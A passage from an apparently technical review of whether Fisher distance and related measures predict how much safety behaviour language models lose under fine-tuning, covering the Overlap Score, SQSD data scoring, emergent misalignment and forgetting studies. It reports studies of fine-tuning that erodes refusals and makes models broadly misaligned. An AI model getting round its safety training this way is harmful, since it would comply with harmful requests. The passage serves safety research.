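Random projection shortens the gradients without assuming a particular form for the matrix. Springer and colleagues used it to estimate the safety Fisher one module at a time. For each of 100 safe completions from BeaverTails, a public collection of questions and answers with safety labels, they flattened each module's gradient into a vector and multiplied it by a random matrix of positive and negative signs to get 4,096 numbers. They then averaged the outer products of these shorter vectors. Applying the same projection to a weight change gives their Overlap Score, an estimate of the squared Fisher distance.

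A random projection preserves dot products only approximately. If the projection to $m$ dimensions is scaled to preserve lengths on average, the squared dot product comes out on average as about

$$(g^\top \Delta\theta)^2 + \frac{\|g\|^2\,\|\Delta\theta\|^2}{m}$$

The extra term is a multiple of the squared raw parameter distance. It exceeds the other term whenever the cosine between the gradient and the weight change is below $1/\sqrt{4096}$, or about 0.016. Two random directions in a space of 16.8 million dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.0002. Even if the cosine between the fine-tuning weight change and a safety gradient were 50 times larger than that, the projected score would still mostly measure raw distance. This is a serious problem for any test of whether Fisher distance predicts better than raw distance. Computing the dot products before projecting avoids it.

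Sweeney's results for a related method are more encouraging. With 4,096 random features, its rankings of task similarity in the internal layers of two image models had a correlation of at least 0.994 with the exact rankings. But Sweeney compared Fisher matrices with each other, and their similarities are probably much larger than the overlap between a weight change and a single gradient.

### True and empirical Fisher

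The derivation of the Fisher distance averages over the model's own answers, but the empirical Fisher uses gradients on answers from a dataset. Guo and colleagues used refusals as the target answers, and Springer and colleagues used the BeaverTails completions, so both groups measured an empirical safety Fisher.

The difference is very large for a model that nearly always refuses. Let $p$ be the probability of refusal and consider sensitivity to its logit. The gradient of the log-probability is $1-p$ for a refusal and $-p$ for compliance. The true Fisher weights the two squares by their probabilities, whereas the empirical Fisher with a refusal as the target uses only the first:

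$$F_{\text{true}} = p(1-p)^2 + (1-p)p^2 = p(1-p), \qquad F_{\text{emp}} = (1-p)^2$$

| Refusal probability | True Fisher | Empirical Fisher | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 9 |
| 0.99 | 0.0099 | 0.0001 | 99 |
| 0.999 | 0.000999 | 0.000001 | 999 |

The ratio of the empirical Fisher to the true Fisher varies between models and between prompts, so it can distort comparisons. Raising the refusal probability from 0.9 to 0.99 lowers the empirical Fisher by a factor of 100 but the true Fisher by a factor of only 9. Guo and colleagues saw a drop of two orders of magnitude after safety training, but the true matrix may have changed less. Within one model, a prompt with a refusal probability of 0.5 has about 25 times the weight of a prompt at 0.99 in the true Fisher, and 2,500 times the weight in the empirical one. A few uncertain prompts can therefore dominate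 the empirical matrix and make its spectrum look more concentrated.

*Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent* (Kunstner, Balles and Hennig, 2019) gives the general version of this objection. As a model approaches a perfect fit to its training answers, the empirical Fisher goes to zero, but the true Fisher generally doesn't. The empirical Fisher can also get the direction wrong as well as the scale. On one small regression problem, training steps based on the two matrices pointed in almost opposite directions.

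Kunstner and colleagues argue that the empirical Fisher matrix converges to the true Fisher matrix only if the model can reproduce the true distribution of answers and there is enough data for the model's size. The usual defense of the empirical Fisher is only that the two converge once the model fits the data well. Accuracy isn't sufficient, because a chat model may refuse every harmful request in its own words and still give a low probability to the particular refusals in a dataset.

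Their remedy is to sample one answer per prompt from the model and compute the gradient on that answer. This gives an unbiased estimate of the true Fisher. The gradient takes the same compute as for the empirical Fisher, although a language model also has to generate the answer. For refusals, the estimate would be very noisy. When the probability of refusal is $p = 0.99$, compliance accounts for 99% of the true Fisher, but there is about a 37% chance that 100 sampled answers include no compliance. The estimate is then 0.0001, the same as the empirical Fisher. With only two possible answers, one can compute both gradients, weight their squares by the answers' probabilities and get 0.0099 every time, but there are far too many possible full-length answers to do this.

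van de Ven (2025), in *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning*, compared several estimates of the diagonal inside elastic weight consolidation. The network learned five image tasks in a row, each with two classes, so exact averaging over answers was possible.

| Estimate of the diagonal | Final accuracy | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| Exact, all images | 84.91% | 972 s |
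| Exact, 500 images | 84.57% | 668 s |
| One sampled answer per image | 83.77% | 817 s |
| Empirical | 83.28% | 817 s |
| No penalty | 69.53% | 627 s |

Van de Ven compares four estimates of the Fisher matrix and recommends using fewer examples before resorting to a cruder formula. The differences among the estimates are weak evidence for this, because the standard errors are around 0.7 points and the best results were nearly identical on an easier set of tasks. There is stronger evidence that the choice of estimate affects scale. Some popular software libraries sum the gradients of a whole batch before squaring them, so gradients with opposite signs cancel. On the easier tasks, this version needed a penalty strength orders of magnitude larger than the exact version did. A penalty strength or distance threshold from one paper may therefore be useless with another paper's code.

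### What the measured spectra look like

In Springer and colleagues' estimates, a few eigenvalues are much larger than the rest in every type of module, and the pattern is similar from layer to layer. Guo and colleagues' comparison of safety prompts with science questions from the SciQ dataset shows how steeply the eigenvalues decay. They used a model that they had not yet given extra safety training. The table gives the largest eigenvalue's share of the total and the combined share of the five largest.

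| Layer | Largest, safety | Largest, SciQ | Top five, safety | Top five, SciQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 | 62.6% | 14.3% | 75.6% | 39.7% |
| 30 | 71.8% | 22.3% | 84.6% | 47.3% |
| 31 | 43.1% | 18.5% | 55.5% | 36.5% |
| All layers | 49.1% | 27.1% | 65.7% | 51.6% |

A Fisher matrix estimated from 100 samples is a sum of 100 outer products, so it has at most 100 nonzero eigenvalues. In a module with 16.8 million weights, such an estimate assigns zero sensitivity to more than 99.999% of the dimensions, regardless of the model. Springer and colleagues prove that the Fisher matrix of a module of width $d$ has rank at most $r \times d$ if the module's error signals stay within $r$ dimensions. With $d = 4{,}096$ and $r = 10$, that limit is 40,960, which 100 samples cannot test because the rank of their estimate never exceeds 100.

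The small sample doesn't explain the steep decay, though. If the 100 gradients were perpendicular and equally long, each eigenvalue would account for 1% of the total. Guo and colleagues counted only the 64 largest eigenvalues, which inflates the shares somewhat. Even if the other 36 were as large as the remaining shares allow, the largest eigenvalue would still account for at least 41% of the total on safety prompts and no more than 27% on SciQ, so the cutoff can't explain the difference between the two tasks.

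Refusals resemble one another, which could explain much of the concentration on safety prompts. If 100 gradients of equal length all had a cosine of 0.4 with one another, the largest eigenvalue would account for about 41% of the sum of the eigenvalues. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) finds that one source of this similarity is repeated first tokens in refusal data, which can concentrate the gradients in a few directions. A safety Fisher built from more varied refusals might look less concentrated even for the same model.

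The estimated ranks of 8 for safety and 11 for SciQ are less reliable than the shares. Guo and colleagues estimate each rank by counting the eigenvalues larger than the average, a rule called the Kaiser criterion. The average depends on the size of the matrix, so more samples could change both counts.

The rank limit matters more for restricting training than for measuring distance. For a fixed weight change, the squared distance estimated from 100 samples is noisy but correct on average. A method that blocks training along the measured directions does not restrict changes along unseen directions. A random sample of 100 harmful requests has a 37% chance of missing a type that makes up 1% of all harmful requests.

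### Targets, length, seeds and cost

The choice of target answers can change the Fisher matrix even when the prompts are identical. Sweeney gave Llama-3.1-8B questions that ended in "The answer is" and changed only the pair of words it had to answer with, such as "Yes" and "No" or "True" and "False". The activations before the answer were the same for every pair, but the gradients differed, as did how much training on one pair helped with another. Sweeney's Fisher estimate identified the most useful pair in 66.7% of cases, compared with 20% for a measure based on activations alone. Replacing "I cannot" with "I'm sorry" in the refusal targets could likewise change the measured safety directions.

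Answer length affects both the scale of the Fisher matrix and the behavior it reflects. The log-probability of an answer is a sum over its tokens, but training software often reports the average per token. For a 200-token answer, averaging makes the gradient 200 times smaller and its contribution to the matrix 40,000 times smaller. Long answers also include many tokens that come after the model has refused. Since Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning mostly changes the first few tokens, a matrix built from whole answers may reflect a lot of wording that has little to do with safety.

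The random seed determines the choice of prompts and, with projection, the random signs. Guo and colleagues used five estimation seeds when they measured how fine-tuning changes the safety Fisher, but gave no error bars for the shares in the table. The projection seed may matter less for comparisons between tasks, since Sweeney's similarity rankings had an average correlation of 0.982 across seeds.

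Storage is a tighter constraint than computing time. At 32 bits, 100 full gradients of a seven-billion-weight model take 2.8 TB. Projecting them to 4,096 numbers for each of the 224 weight matrices in the layers of Llama-2-7b-Chat reduces this to about 370 MB. Yusupov and colleagues needed about 40 minutes on one H100 GPU to build their cross-layer approximation for a one-billion-weight model from 200 text sequences, and computing the gradients took less than four minutes of that. At that rate, gradients for 1,000 prompts on a seven-billion-weight model would take roughly two hours, so using far more than 100 prompts is feasible in terms of computing time.

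## Tests of distance measures on safety behavior

Few studies have compared a geometric measure of fine-tuning with how much safety the model lost. Only Springer and colleagues appear to have used an estimate of Fisher distance. Others have used related quantities, such as the angle between a weight change and a gradient, movement toward a deliberately harmful model, or changes in a model's activations.

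### The Overlap Score

Springer and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B-Instruct and LLaMA-3.2-3B-Instruct on seven datasets, using both LoRA and full fine-tuning, for a total of 28 models. For each weight matrix, their Overlap Score is

$$\text{OS} = \big(P\,\text{vec}(\Delta W)\big)^\top F\,\big(P\,\text{vec}(\Delta W)\big)$$

where $\text{vec}(\Delta W)$ is the weight change as one long vector, $P$ is the random projection to 4,096 numbers, and $F$ is the safety Fisher in that smaller space. They averaged the score over the weight matrices in each layer.

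Three of the datasets were benign: the dialogue summaries in SamSum, 100 random Alpaca examples, and 100 random school mathematics problems from GSM8K. The openly harmful dataset, Pure Bad, contained 100 harmful requests with answers that comply. The other three, which the researchers called "seemingly benign", were 100 examples of risky financial advice, 100 of bad medical advice, and Alpaca Top 100, a set of Alpaca examples that an earlier gradient-matching method had selected as likely to damage Llama-2-7b-Chat. Gemini-2.5-Flash rated each model's answers to 520 AdvBench prompts from 1 to 5, with 5 the most harmful. The table gives the average ratings.

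| Training data | Qwen, full | LLaMA, full | Qwen, LoRA | LLaMA, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.24 | 1.11 |
| SamSum | 2.15 | 1.77 | 2.07 | 1.10 |
| Alpaca Random 100 | 2.92 | 1.76 | 2.68 | 1.31 |
| GSM8K Random 100 | 3.42 | 1.38 | 3.63 | 1.10 |
| Alpaca Top 100 | 3.68 | 3.70 | 3.15 | 1.18 |
| Risky financial advice | 3.78 | 3.82 | 3.94 | 4.71 |
| Bad medical advice | 3.86 | 3.65 | 3.92 | 2.46 |
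| Pure Bad | 3.98 | 4.51 | 4.55 | 4.89 |

With full fine-tuning, the Overlap Scores for Pure Bad and the two bad-advice datasets were well above those for the benign datasets. Alpaca Top 100 made both models about as harmful as the bad-advice datasets did, but its scores were similar to those of the benign datasets.

That exception matters more than one miss in seven normally would, because Alpaca Top 100 and Alpaca Random 100 are the closest thing in the experiment to a controlled comparison. They come from the same collection and have the same prompt template and number of examples. In LLaMA, one raised the harmfulness rating to 3.70 and the other to only 1.76, but the Overlap Score didn't clearly separate them. Springer and colleagues suggest that noise from the random projection or the diversity of Alpaca may be responsible.

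After full fine-tuning on GSM8K, a benign dataset, Qwen had a harmfulness rating of 3.42, which is closer to the rating for Pure Bad than to the one for SamSum. If the score was low for all the benign datasets, as the researchers describe, then it understated the harm here, and for Qwen it matched the type of data better than the harmfulness of the resulting model. The researchers show the scores only in plots and give no correlation with harmfulness.

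The score had no clear relation to harmfulness under LoRA. LLaMA's LoRA models had the widest range of ratings in the experiment, from 1.10 to 4.89, which should have made a relation easy to see. Springer and colleagues suspect that LoRA adds new dominant directions to the weight matrices, which would make the original Fisher matrix a worse guide. The LoRA runs also made three passes through the data, while the full fine-tuning runs made only one, so the type of fine-tuning wasn't the only difference.

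The paper doesn't report raw parameter distance. Doubling a weight change quadruples its Overlap Score whatever its direction, so larger updates alone could explain the higher scores. The design partly controls for this, because full fine-tuning took 25 steps at the same learning rate for each of the six datasets with 100 examples. But the same number of steps can move the weights different distances, because updates from similar examples add up, while updates from varied examples partly cancel out. The bad medical advice examples are probably more alike than a sample of Alpaca, so raw distance might produce the same ranking, including the low score for Alpaca Top 100.

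The random projection makes this harder to rule out because it adds a term to the score, and within a given weight matrix that term ranks the datasets exactly by raw distance.

Springer and colleagues present the score as a way to assess risk before deployment from only the training data and a precomputed Fisher matrix. However, computing the score also requires the final weight change, so someone has to fine-tune the model first and could then test it directly on harmful prompts. The score would be more useful for safety behaviors that have no good test set.

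Guo and colleagues also compared the safety Fisher with the loss of refusals, but they measured the change in its largest eigenvalue rather than a distance. After fine-tuning on 100 benign examples, this eigenvalue was 11.2 times larger in the output matrix of the last layer's feed-forward block, compared with 1.2 times larger for science questions. Attack success rates in their experiments rose from near zero to as much as 85.7%, while accuracy on the science questions fell by about 10%.

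Part of that increase in the eigenvalue may just reflect the loss of refusals. With refusals as the target answers, the empirical Fisher in the two-outcome example is $(1-p)^2$, so a fall in the refusal probability $p$ from 0.99 to 0.967 multiplies it by 11. This can't be the whole explanation, because the eigenvalues in the middle layers fell. But a measure that rises whenever refusals become less likely can't be an independent predictor of lost refusals.

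### The angle to a single gradient

A result from Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, seems to count against geometric predictors. Emergent misalignment is the tendency of a model fine-tuned on narrow bad examples, such as insecure code, to give harmful answers to unrelated questions. Nadaf measured it in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct with a margin between two fixed answers to the same question $q$, a misaligned answer $a^+$ and an aligned answer $a^-$:

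$$M(\theta) = \log \pi_\theta(a^+ \mid q) - \log \pi_\theta(a^- \mid q)$$

The gradient of $M$ is the direction in weight space that raises the margin fastest. Nadaf computed the cosine between this gradient and various weight changes, averaged over 195 pairs of answers. A cosine of 1 means the two point in the same direction, and 0 means they are perpendicular.

| Weight change | Average cosine |
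|---|---|
| First step on insecure code | 0.0194 |
| First step on the same code, framed as teaching material | 0.0179 |
| First step on secure code | 0.0184 |
| First step on benign chat | 0.0235 |
| Full training on bad medical advice | 0.0028 |
| Full training on risky financial advice | 0.0037 |
| Full training on extreme sports advice | 0.0033 |
| Random direction | 0.000003 |

The three fully trained models were broadly misaligned, but their weight changes had much smaller cosines than the change from a single training step on benign chat. Anyone using the cosine to measure risk would have flagged the harmless step but not the misaligned models.

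This tests one gradient direction, not Fisher distance. A cosine does not depend on the length of the weight change, which matters a great deal when comparing a first step with a complete training run. To first order, the change in the margin is the product of the gradient's length, the length of the move and the cosine, so a run that moves 50 times as far as the first step, with a cosine one-seventh as large, changes the margin about seven times as much.

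The squared Fisher distance also averages $(g^\top\Delta\theta)^2$ over gradients for many answers. A weight change perpendicular to one gradient can line up with others, and squaring prevents positive and negative effects from canceling. Nadaf's questions were open-ended and unrelated to the training data, whereas a safety Fisher uses requests the model should refuse. Nadaf points out that a small cosine at the starting weights doesn't mean an update failed to raise the margin, and that the full runs and the first steps on code used different subject matter.

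The cosines do matter for the Overlap Score, though. If a weight change has a cosine of 0.003 with a safety gradient and the score is estimated from a projection to 4,096 numbers, about 96% of the estimate reflects raw distance. Cosines within a single weight matrix of a smaller model may well be larger, but nobody has reported them for the 28 models that Springer and colleagues trained.

Another of Nadaf's measurements is more relevant to Fisher distance. Nadaf built an eight-dimensional subspace from the weight changes of the three misaligned models and measured the curvature of a behavioral loss within it. The total curvature was 6.92 times that of a random subspace of the same size, so misaligning updates seem to lie in sensitive directions. But any training may favor sensitive directions over random ones, and Nadaf didn't test a subspace built from benign fine-tuning runs, so the result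 doesn't show that curvature distinguishes harmful training from harmless training.

Nadaf also tested whether the first step predicts later changes. For each group of related questions, the first step's predicted effect on the margin correlated at 0.77 to 0.80 with the actual change over as many as 375 steps. The prediction from one dataset worked almost as well for the other, because the correlation mostly reflects that some questions have margins that are easy to move. It therefore doesn't identify which dataset is dangerous. When generating their own answers, models trained on insecure code were misaligned 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, compared with 4.5% to 8.0% for models trained on the same code framed as teaching material, the reverse of the expected order.

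### Drift toward a harmful model

Measuring movement toward a known harmful model gives better predictions. In *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned each aligned model on 3,000 unsafe examples and used the resulting weight change as the danger direction. They got a safety direction by training on preference data that favors safe answers. They measure drift as the dot product of a weight change with the unit vector along one of these directions. This measure uses no Fisher weighting and, unlike Fisher distance, can be positive or negative.

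They tracked this drift in three models on both Dolly and Alpaca. In all six runs, the weights moved steadily in the danger direction as safety declined, and barely moved in the safety direction. More data increased both the drift and the loss of safety. For Qwen3-8B, increasing the number of Alpaca examples from 3,000 to 50,000 raised the final drift from about 8 to 12 and lowered the safety score from 3.8 to −0.3. Raw distance probably rose too, but they don't report it.

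The lack of movement in the safety direction shows that longer training doesn't increase every projection. But the safety direction is a weak control, because Wang and colleagues made it by a different method from the danger direction. They made the danger direction by training the model to imitate given answers, as in the benign runs, so any imitation training might cause some of the drift. Measuring drift toward a model trained on a second benign dataset would have tested this.

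They then turned the idea into a score for individual training examples, called SQSD. For an example $z$, they compute the weight change $\Delta W_m(z)$ from a single gradient step in each module $m$, scale it to length 1, and compare it with the danger and safety directions:

$$\text{SQSD}(z) = \sum_m \left\langle \frac{\Delta W_m(z)}{\|\Delta W_m(z)\|},\; \hat V_{\text{danger},m} - \hat V_{\text{safety},m} \right\rangle$$

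To test the score, they ranked the examples in each dataset, took five groups of 1,000 examples ranging from highest to lowest risk, and fine-tuned a separate model on each group. The table gives the attack success rates on harmful questions when the danger direction was built from BeaverTails.

| Model and data | Highest risk | Second | Third | Fourth | Lowest risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, Dolly | 71.3% | 29.5% | 10.2% | 7.3% | 2.6% |
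| Qwen3-8B, Alpaca | 50.9% | 19.1% | 18.7% | 7.3% | 3.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Dolly | 79.8% | 57.3% | 37.5% | 5.3% | 4.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Alpaca | 65.8% | 27.3% | 25.5% | 9.6% | 0.4% |
| Llama-2-7b, Dolly | 45.3% | 14.7% | 5.5% | 2.6% | 0.4% |
| Llama-2-7b, Alpaca | 30.0% | 1.5% | 2.0% | 0.0% | 0.2% |

This is the strongest predictive result among the studies, because the researchers computed the scores before training the models they tested. With a second danger direction from the Aegis dataset included, the attack success rate fell at every step from highest to lowest risk in 10 of 12 cases.

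A reward model that rated the safety of each training example provided much of the same information without any geometry. It produced an average gap of 43.8 percentage points between the highest and lowest groups, compared with 49.9 for SQSD. SQSD was much better at ordering the groups in between, which the reward model ordered correctly in only one of six cases.

Wang and colleagues also ran the test without scaling the update to length 1. For Qwen3-8B on Dolly, the gap between the highest and lowest groups fell from 68.7 points to 12.5. Unscaled scores tend to be higher for examples with short answers, which aren't always the harmful ones. This is the closest any of the studies comes to comparing size with direction, and including the update's size made the prediction worse. The result covers only the first step on a single example, so the total distance moved in a long training run could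 still be informative.

The scores also transferred between models. When examples were ranked with Llama-3.1-8B and then used to train Qwen3-8B, attack success rates ranged from 42.6% for the highest-scoring group to 1.6% for the lowest. Part of the risk therefore seems to come from the examples themselves. This means a developer could score the data on a small model, but it also weakens the case that the details of one model's local geometry determine the damage.

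Guo and colleagues found much less difference between groups of training examples. Random subsets of benign data damaged refusals about as much as subsets whose gradients conflicted most and least with safety. The results may be compatible, because a gradient at the starting weights is a different reference direction from the weight change over a complete harmful run. Wang and colleagues tested Bi-Anchor, the method that had selected Alpaca Top 100. When they used its gradient version with Qwen3-8B and Dolly, training on the group with the highest predicted risk gave an attack success rate of only 3.5%, compared with 38.7% for the middle group.

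### Two meanings of "Fisher score"

Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Geometry Collapses*, studied guard models, which screen prompts for harmful content before another model handles them. They fine-tuned three guard models on 2,000 Alpaca examples and concluded that geometric structure predicts safety more reliably than the size of the change does. One of their two main geometric measures is called a Fisher score, but it has nothing to do with the Fisher matrix. It measures how well a model's activations separate harmful prompts from benign ones:

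$$\text{FS} = \frac{\|\mu_h - \mu_b\|}{\sigma_h + \sigma_b}$$

Here $\mu_h$ and $\mu_b$ are the average activations for harmful and benign prompts, and $\sigma_h$ and $\sigma_b$ measure the spread within each group. If the averages are 10 apart and each spread is 5, the score is 1. This score and the Fisher matrix are both named after the statistician Ronald Fisher, but the score's formula contains neither gradients nor output probabilities. The study's training penalty also uses "Fisher weights", which are averages of squared activations.

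The table compares the Fisher score with safety drift, the average distance that activations moved along a set of safety-related directions. The last version of each model was trained with a penalty meant to limit that movement.

| Guard model | Version | Refusal rate | Safety drift | Fisher score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian | Original | 85% | 0 | 0.68 |
| | Fine-tuned | 0% | 48.64 | 0.00 |
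| | With penalty | 75% | 30.44 | 0.55 |
| LlamaGuard-3 | Original | 5% | 0 | 0.62 |
| | Fine-tuned | 15% | 45.99 | 0.47 |
| | With penalty | 25% | 38.00 | 0.54 |
| WildGuard | Original | 35% | 0 | 0.97 |
| | Fine-tuned | 5% | 17.21 | 1.01 |
| | With penalty | 20% | 17.17 | 1.08 |

These figures don't support the conclusion. Fine-tuning LlamaGuard-3 raised its refusal rate but lowered its Fisher score, and fine-tuning WildGuard did the opposite. Comparing the three versions of each guard model with one another gives nine pairs. The version with the higher Fisher score had the higher refusal rate in five pairs, and the version with the lower drift had the higher refusal rate in seven.

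Neither count is strong evidence, because each refusal rate comes from only 20 harmful prompts. LlamaGuard-3's rise from 5% to 15% is a difference of two prompts. Hossain and colleagues identified refusals by keywords, and 90% of the original LlamaGuard-3's outputs were neither refusals nor compliance, perhaps because guard models are built to classify prompts rather than converse. Their argument against drift relies partly on WildGuard, which lost most of its refusals even though it drifted least. That comparison is weak because activations differ in scale between models.

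*Safety Anchor (2026)* provides better evidence that the size of an activation change is a poor measure of safety. It trained a model on harmful examples while strictly limiting how far the model's activations could move. The model regained its harmful abilities even though its activations moved less than they did in ordinary benign fine-tuning. A limit on the true Fisher distance for the same prompts would be harder to get around this way, at least for small weight changes, because a large shift from refusing to complying would increase the distance.

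A score computed before training would be more useful to developers than any of these. *Skin-Deep (2026)* compares a geometric score of how fragile a model's alignment is with the model's harmful compliance on 50 prompts after benign LoRA training. Among the initially safe models, Gemma had the lowest fragility score and the lowest final compliance. The other models complied with every harmful prompt after the longest training, so the final results can't show whether the score ranks them correctly.

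### What a fair test needs

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have compared raw parameter distance, Fisher distance and KL divergence on safety prompts for the same set of fine-tuned models. The comparison needs to include KL divergence because Fisher distance is meant to approximate it. If KL divergence predicted lost refusals well and Fisher distance did not, the problem would be the approximation. If neither predicted them well, the likely reason would be that fine-tuning often changes the wording of a model's answers without changing how safe they are.

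A formula from Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, makes that second possibility precise. Let $q$ be the original model's failure rate, $P$ the changed model's failure rate, and $D$ the divergence of the changed model from the original. Then

$$D = d_B(P \,\|\, q) + P\,K_{\text{fail}} + (1-P)\,K_{\text{safe}}$$

The first term is the divergence between the two failure rates, and $K_{\text{fail}}$ and $K_{\text{safe}}$ measure the change within the failures and within the safe answers. None of the terms can be negative, so $D$ limits how far the failure rate can rise. For example, if a model complies with 1% of harmful requests, a divergence of 1.175 allows that rate to rise to 40% at most, though it might not rise at all if only the wording changed.

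Reichherzer and colleagues found that the wording terms can be small enough for the divergence to be useful. They took six fine-tuned versions of one model and amplified or reversed fine-tuning's change to the token probabilities. The failure rates of the six versions roughly followed a single curve when plotted against KL divergence, over about four orders of magnitude, but not when plotted against the amount of amplification. The failure was an insecure comparison of secret tokens in code, so the same may not hold for refusals.

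A fair test would also need many more fine-tuned models than the seven per condition that Springer and colleagues had. With seven models, a correlation has to exceed about 0.75 to differ significantly from zero, and showing that one measure predicts better than another takes far more models. A collection like the 150 checkpoints that Fraser and colleagues evaluated would be large enough for a first test. It should include models that moved equally far in raw distance after training on different data, to test whether Fisher distance predicts differences in their safety behavior that raw distance can't.

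Researchers should compute the Fisher distance without random projection and use separate sets of harmful prompts for the distance and the safety test. The safety test should measure the probability of refusal as well as the attack success rate.

Most importantly, a distance measure should be tested on training recipes that weren't used to choose the measure or its settings. For example, a formula fitted to full fine-tuning on Alpaca should be tested on whether it predicts the damage from LoRA training on medical data at a different learning rate. The Overlap Score's failure under LoRA suggests that this test would be hard to pass. Developers need a measure that passes it because they rarely fine-tune with exactly the recipe a researcher studied.

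## Tests of distance measures on forgetting in general

Researchers have compared distance measures more often for lost capabilities than for lost refusals. In these studies, forgetting means that a model gets worse at tasks outside its fine-tuning data, such as mathematics or coding. The most complete comparison covers KL divergence, a Fisher distance and seven other measures, but it used a small image network rather than a language model.

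### An image task with many right answers

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) tried to explain why reinforcement learning (RL) causes less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate given answers, while RL rewards it for correct answers that it produces itself. Comparing possible explanations takes hundreds of training runs, so they designed a task small enough to train on that many times.

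The task, ParityMNIST, uses images of handwritten digits. Any even digit is a correct answer if the image shows an even digit, and any odd digit is correct if it shows an odd one. For an image of a 4, the answers 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 are all correct, so networks with very different output distributions can have the same accuracy.

Suppose the original network, given a 4, assigns a probability of 0.18 to each even digit and 0.02 to each odd digit. Two fine-tuned networks both raise the total for even digits to 0.99 and divide the other 0.01 equally among the odd digits. One spreads the 0.99 equally over the five even digits, and the KL divergence from the original to this network is 0.14. The other puts 0.986 on the digit 0 and 0.001 on each of the other four even digits, and the divergence to it is 3.66.

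Shenfeld and colleagues first trained a network with about 540,000 weights on 500 images of digits and 500 from FashionMNIST, which shows ten kinds of clothing. They then fine-tuned it on the digits alone and measured how much accuracy it lost on the clothing. They used RL with and without a KL penalty, and supervised training with three sets of labels. One set labeled every even digit 0 and every odd digit 1. Another used 0 or 4 for even digits and 1 or 5 for odd ones. The third, called the "oracle" set, came from the always-correct distribution closest in KL divergence to the original network. They varied the learning rate and other settings to produce about 500 checkpoints per method.

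The table gives the $R^2$ of a quadratic curve fitted to predict forgetting from each measure. $R^2$ is the share of the variation in forgetting that the curve accounts for.

| Measure of change | $R^2$ |
|---|---|
| KL divergence from original to fine-tuned (forward) | 0.96 |
| KL divergence from fine-tuned to original (reverse) | 0.93 |
| Total variation (half the summed absolute differences in probability) | 0.80 |
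| Fisher distance | 0.58 |
| Spectral norm of the weight change | 0.58 |
| Euclidean distance between output distributions | 0.56 |
| Euclidean distance between activations | 0.55 |
| Summed absolute change in activations | 0.52 |
| Summed absolute change in weights (L1) | 0.34 |

The Fisher distance did much better than the L1 distance but no better than the spectral norm, which is the most that a change in a weight matrix can stretch an input. The spectral norm uses no data. The table does not include raw parameter distance, so even this study doesn't directly compare it with Fisher distance.

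The number of weights changed was not a useful measure of forgetting either. RL appeared to change very few weights only because a 16-bit number format rounded small updates to zero. In 32-bit arithmetic, RL no longer changed so few weights, and the models performed the same.

The oracle labels provide evidence beyond correlation. Supervised training usually causes more forgetting than RL, but it preserved more accuracy on clothing than RL did when it used these labels, which keep the outputs close to the original. However, the oracle labels closely resemble the random labels of the correct parity used in the network's initial training, so they probably kept the weights close to the original too. The experiment therefore doesn't fully separate the change in outputs from the change in weights.

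### Why the Fisher distance should have done better

Shenfeld and colleagues computed the Fisher matrix on the clothing images but measured KL divergence on the digits. The Fisher distance should therefore have had an advantage, because they measured forgetting on the clothing task.

For small moves, half the squared Fisher distance equals the KL divergence on the clothing images. A standard result, Pinsker's inequality, then limits the loss. The average probability of a correct answer can fall by at most

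$$\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2} D_{\text{KL}}} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\, d_F$$

A Fisher distance of 0.1 would allow a fall of at most about 5 percentage points. A small Fisher distance should rule out severe forgetting, though a large one wouldn't guarantee forgetting. Shenfeld and colleagues nevertheless report that forgetting sometimes occurred even when their weight-based measures showed only small changes.

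One likely reason is that many of the moves were too large for the approximation. The highest learning rate was more than 300 times the lowest. The estimate may also have been poor if it used a diagonal matrix, as the name "Fisher-weighted L2" suggests.

The curve fitting may also have contributed to the low $R^2$. Fisher distance can grow without limit, but accuracy on ten kinds of clothing levels off at about 10%, the rate for random guessing. A quadratic curve fits that shape badly, so a measure could rank the networks correctly and still have a low $R^2$. KL divergence on the clothing images would help show which explanation is right, but the table only includes divergences on the digits.

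### KL divergence in language models

Shenfeld and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, science questions and tool use, and measured forgetting on six general benchmarks. Fitting forgetting to KL divergence on the new task gave an $R^2$ of 0.71. They attribute the weaker fit to noise in their estimates of divergence and accuracy. They don't report an $R^2$ for the Fisher distance or the other measures in this experiment. None of the six benchmarks tests whether the model refuses harmful requests.

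*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2026) found a weaker relation. The researchers trained two small models on instruction following (IFEval), general knowledge (MMLU) and an arithmetic puzzle (Countdown). They used GRPO, a common RL algorithm, and two kinds of supervised fine-tuning, one on correct answers from a larger model and the other on the original model's own correct answers. The table gives the average fall in accuracy on the other tasks, in percentage points, followed by the KL divergence on the new task.

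| Model and new task | Own answers | Larger model's answers | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, IFEval | 6.9 / 52.4 | 26.2 / 61.1 | 1.6 / 2.6 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, MMLU | 34.6 / 39.3 | 28.9 / 48.4 | 0.3 / 4.1 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, Countdown | 25.3 / 796.7 | 24.2 / 1,254.7 | −0.6 / 70.6 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, IFEval | 3.0 / 25.0 | 6.2 / 47.8 | 0.6 / 1.5 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, MMLU | 14.0 / 3.0 | 11.9 / 9.2 | 0.5 / 0.4 |
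| Qwen2.5-1.5B, Countdown | 19.5 / 896.1 | 29.5 / 846.6 | 0.9 / 34.9 |

The correlation between KL divergence and forgetting across all 18 runs is 0.52, so a linear fit has an $R^2$ of 0.27. The rank correlation is 0.54, so the very large divergences on Countdown aren't the only reason the relation is weak.

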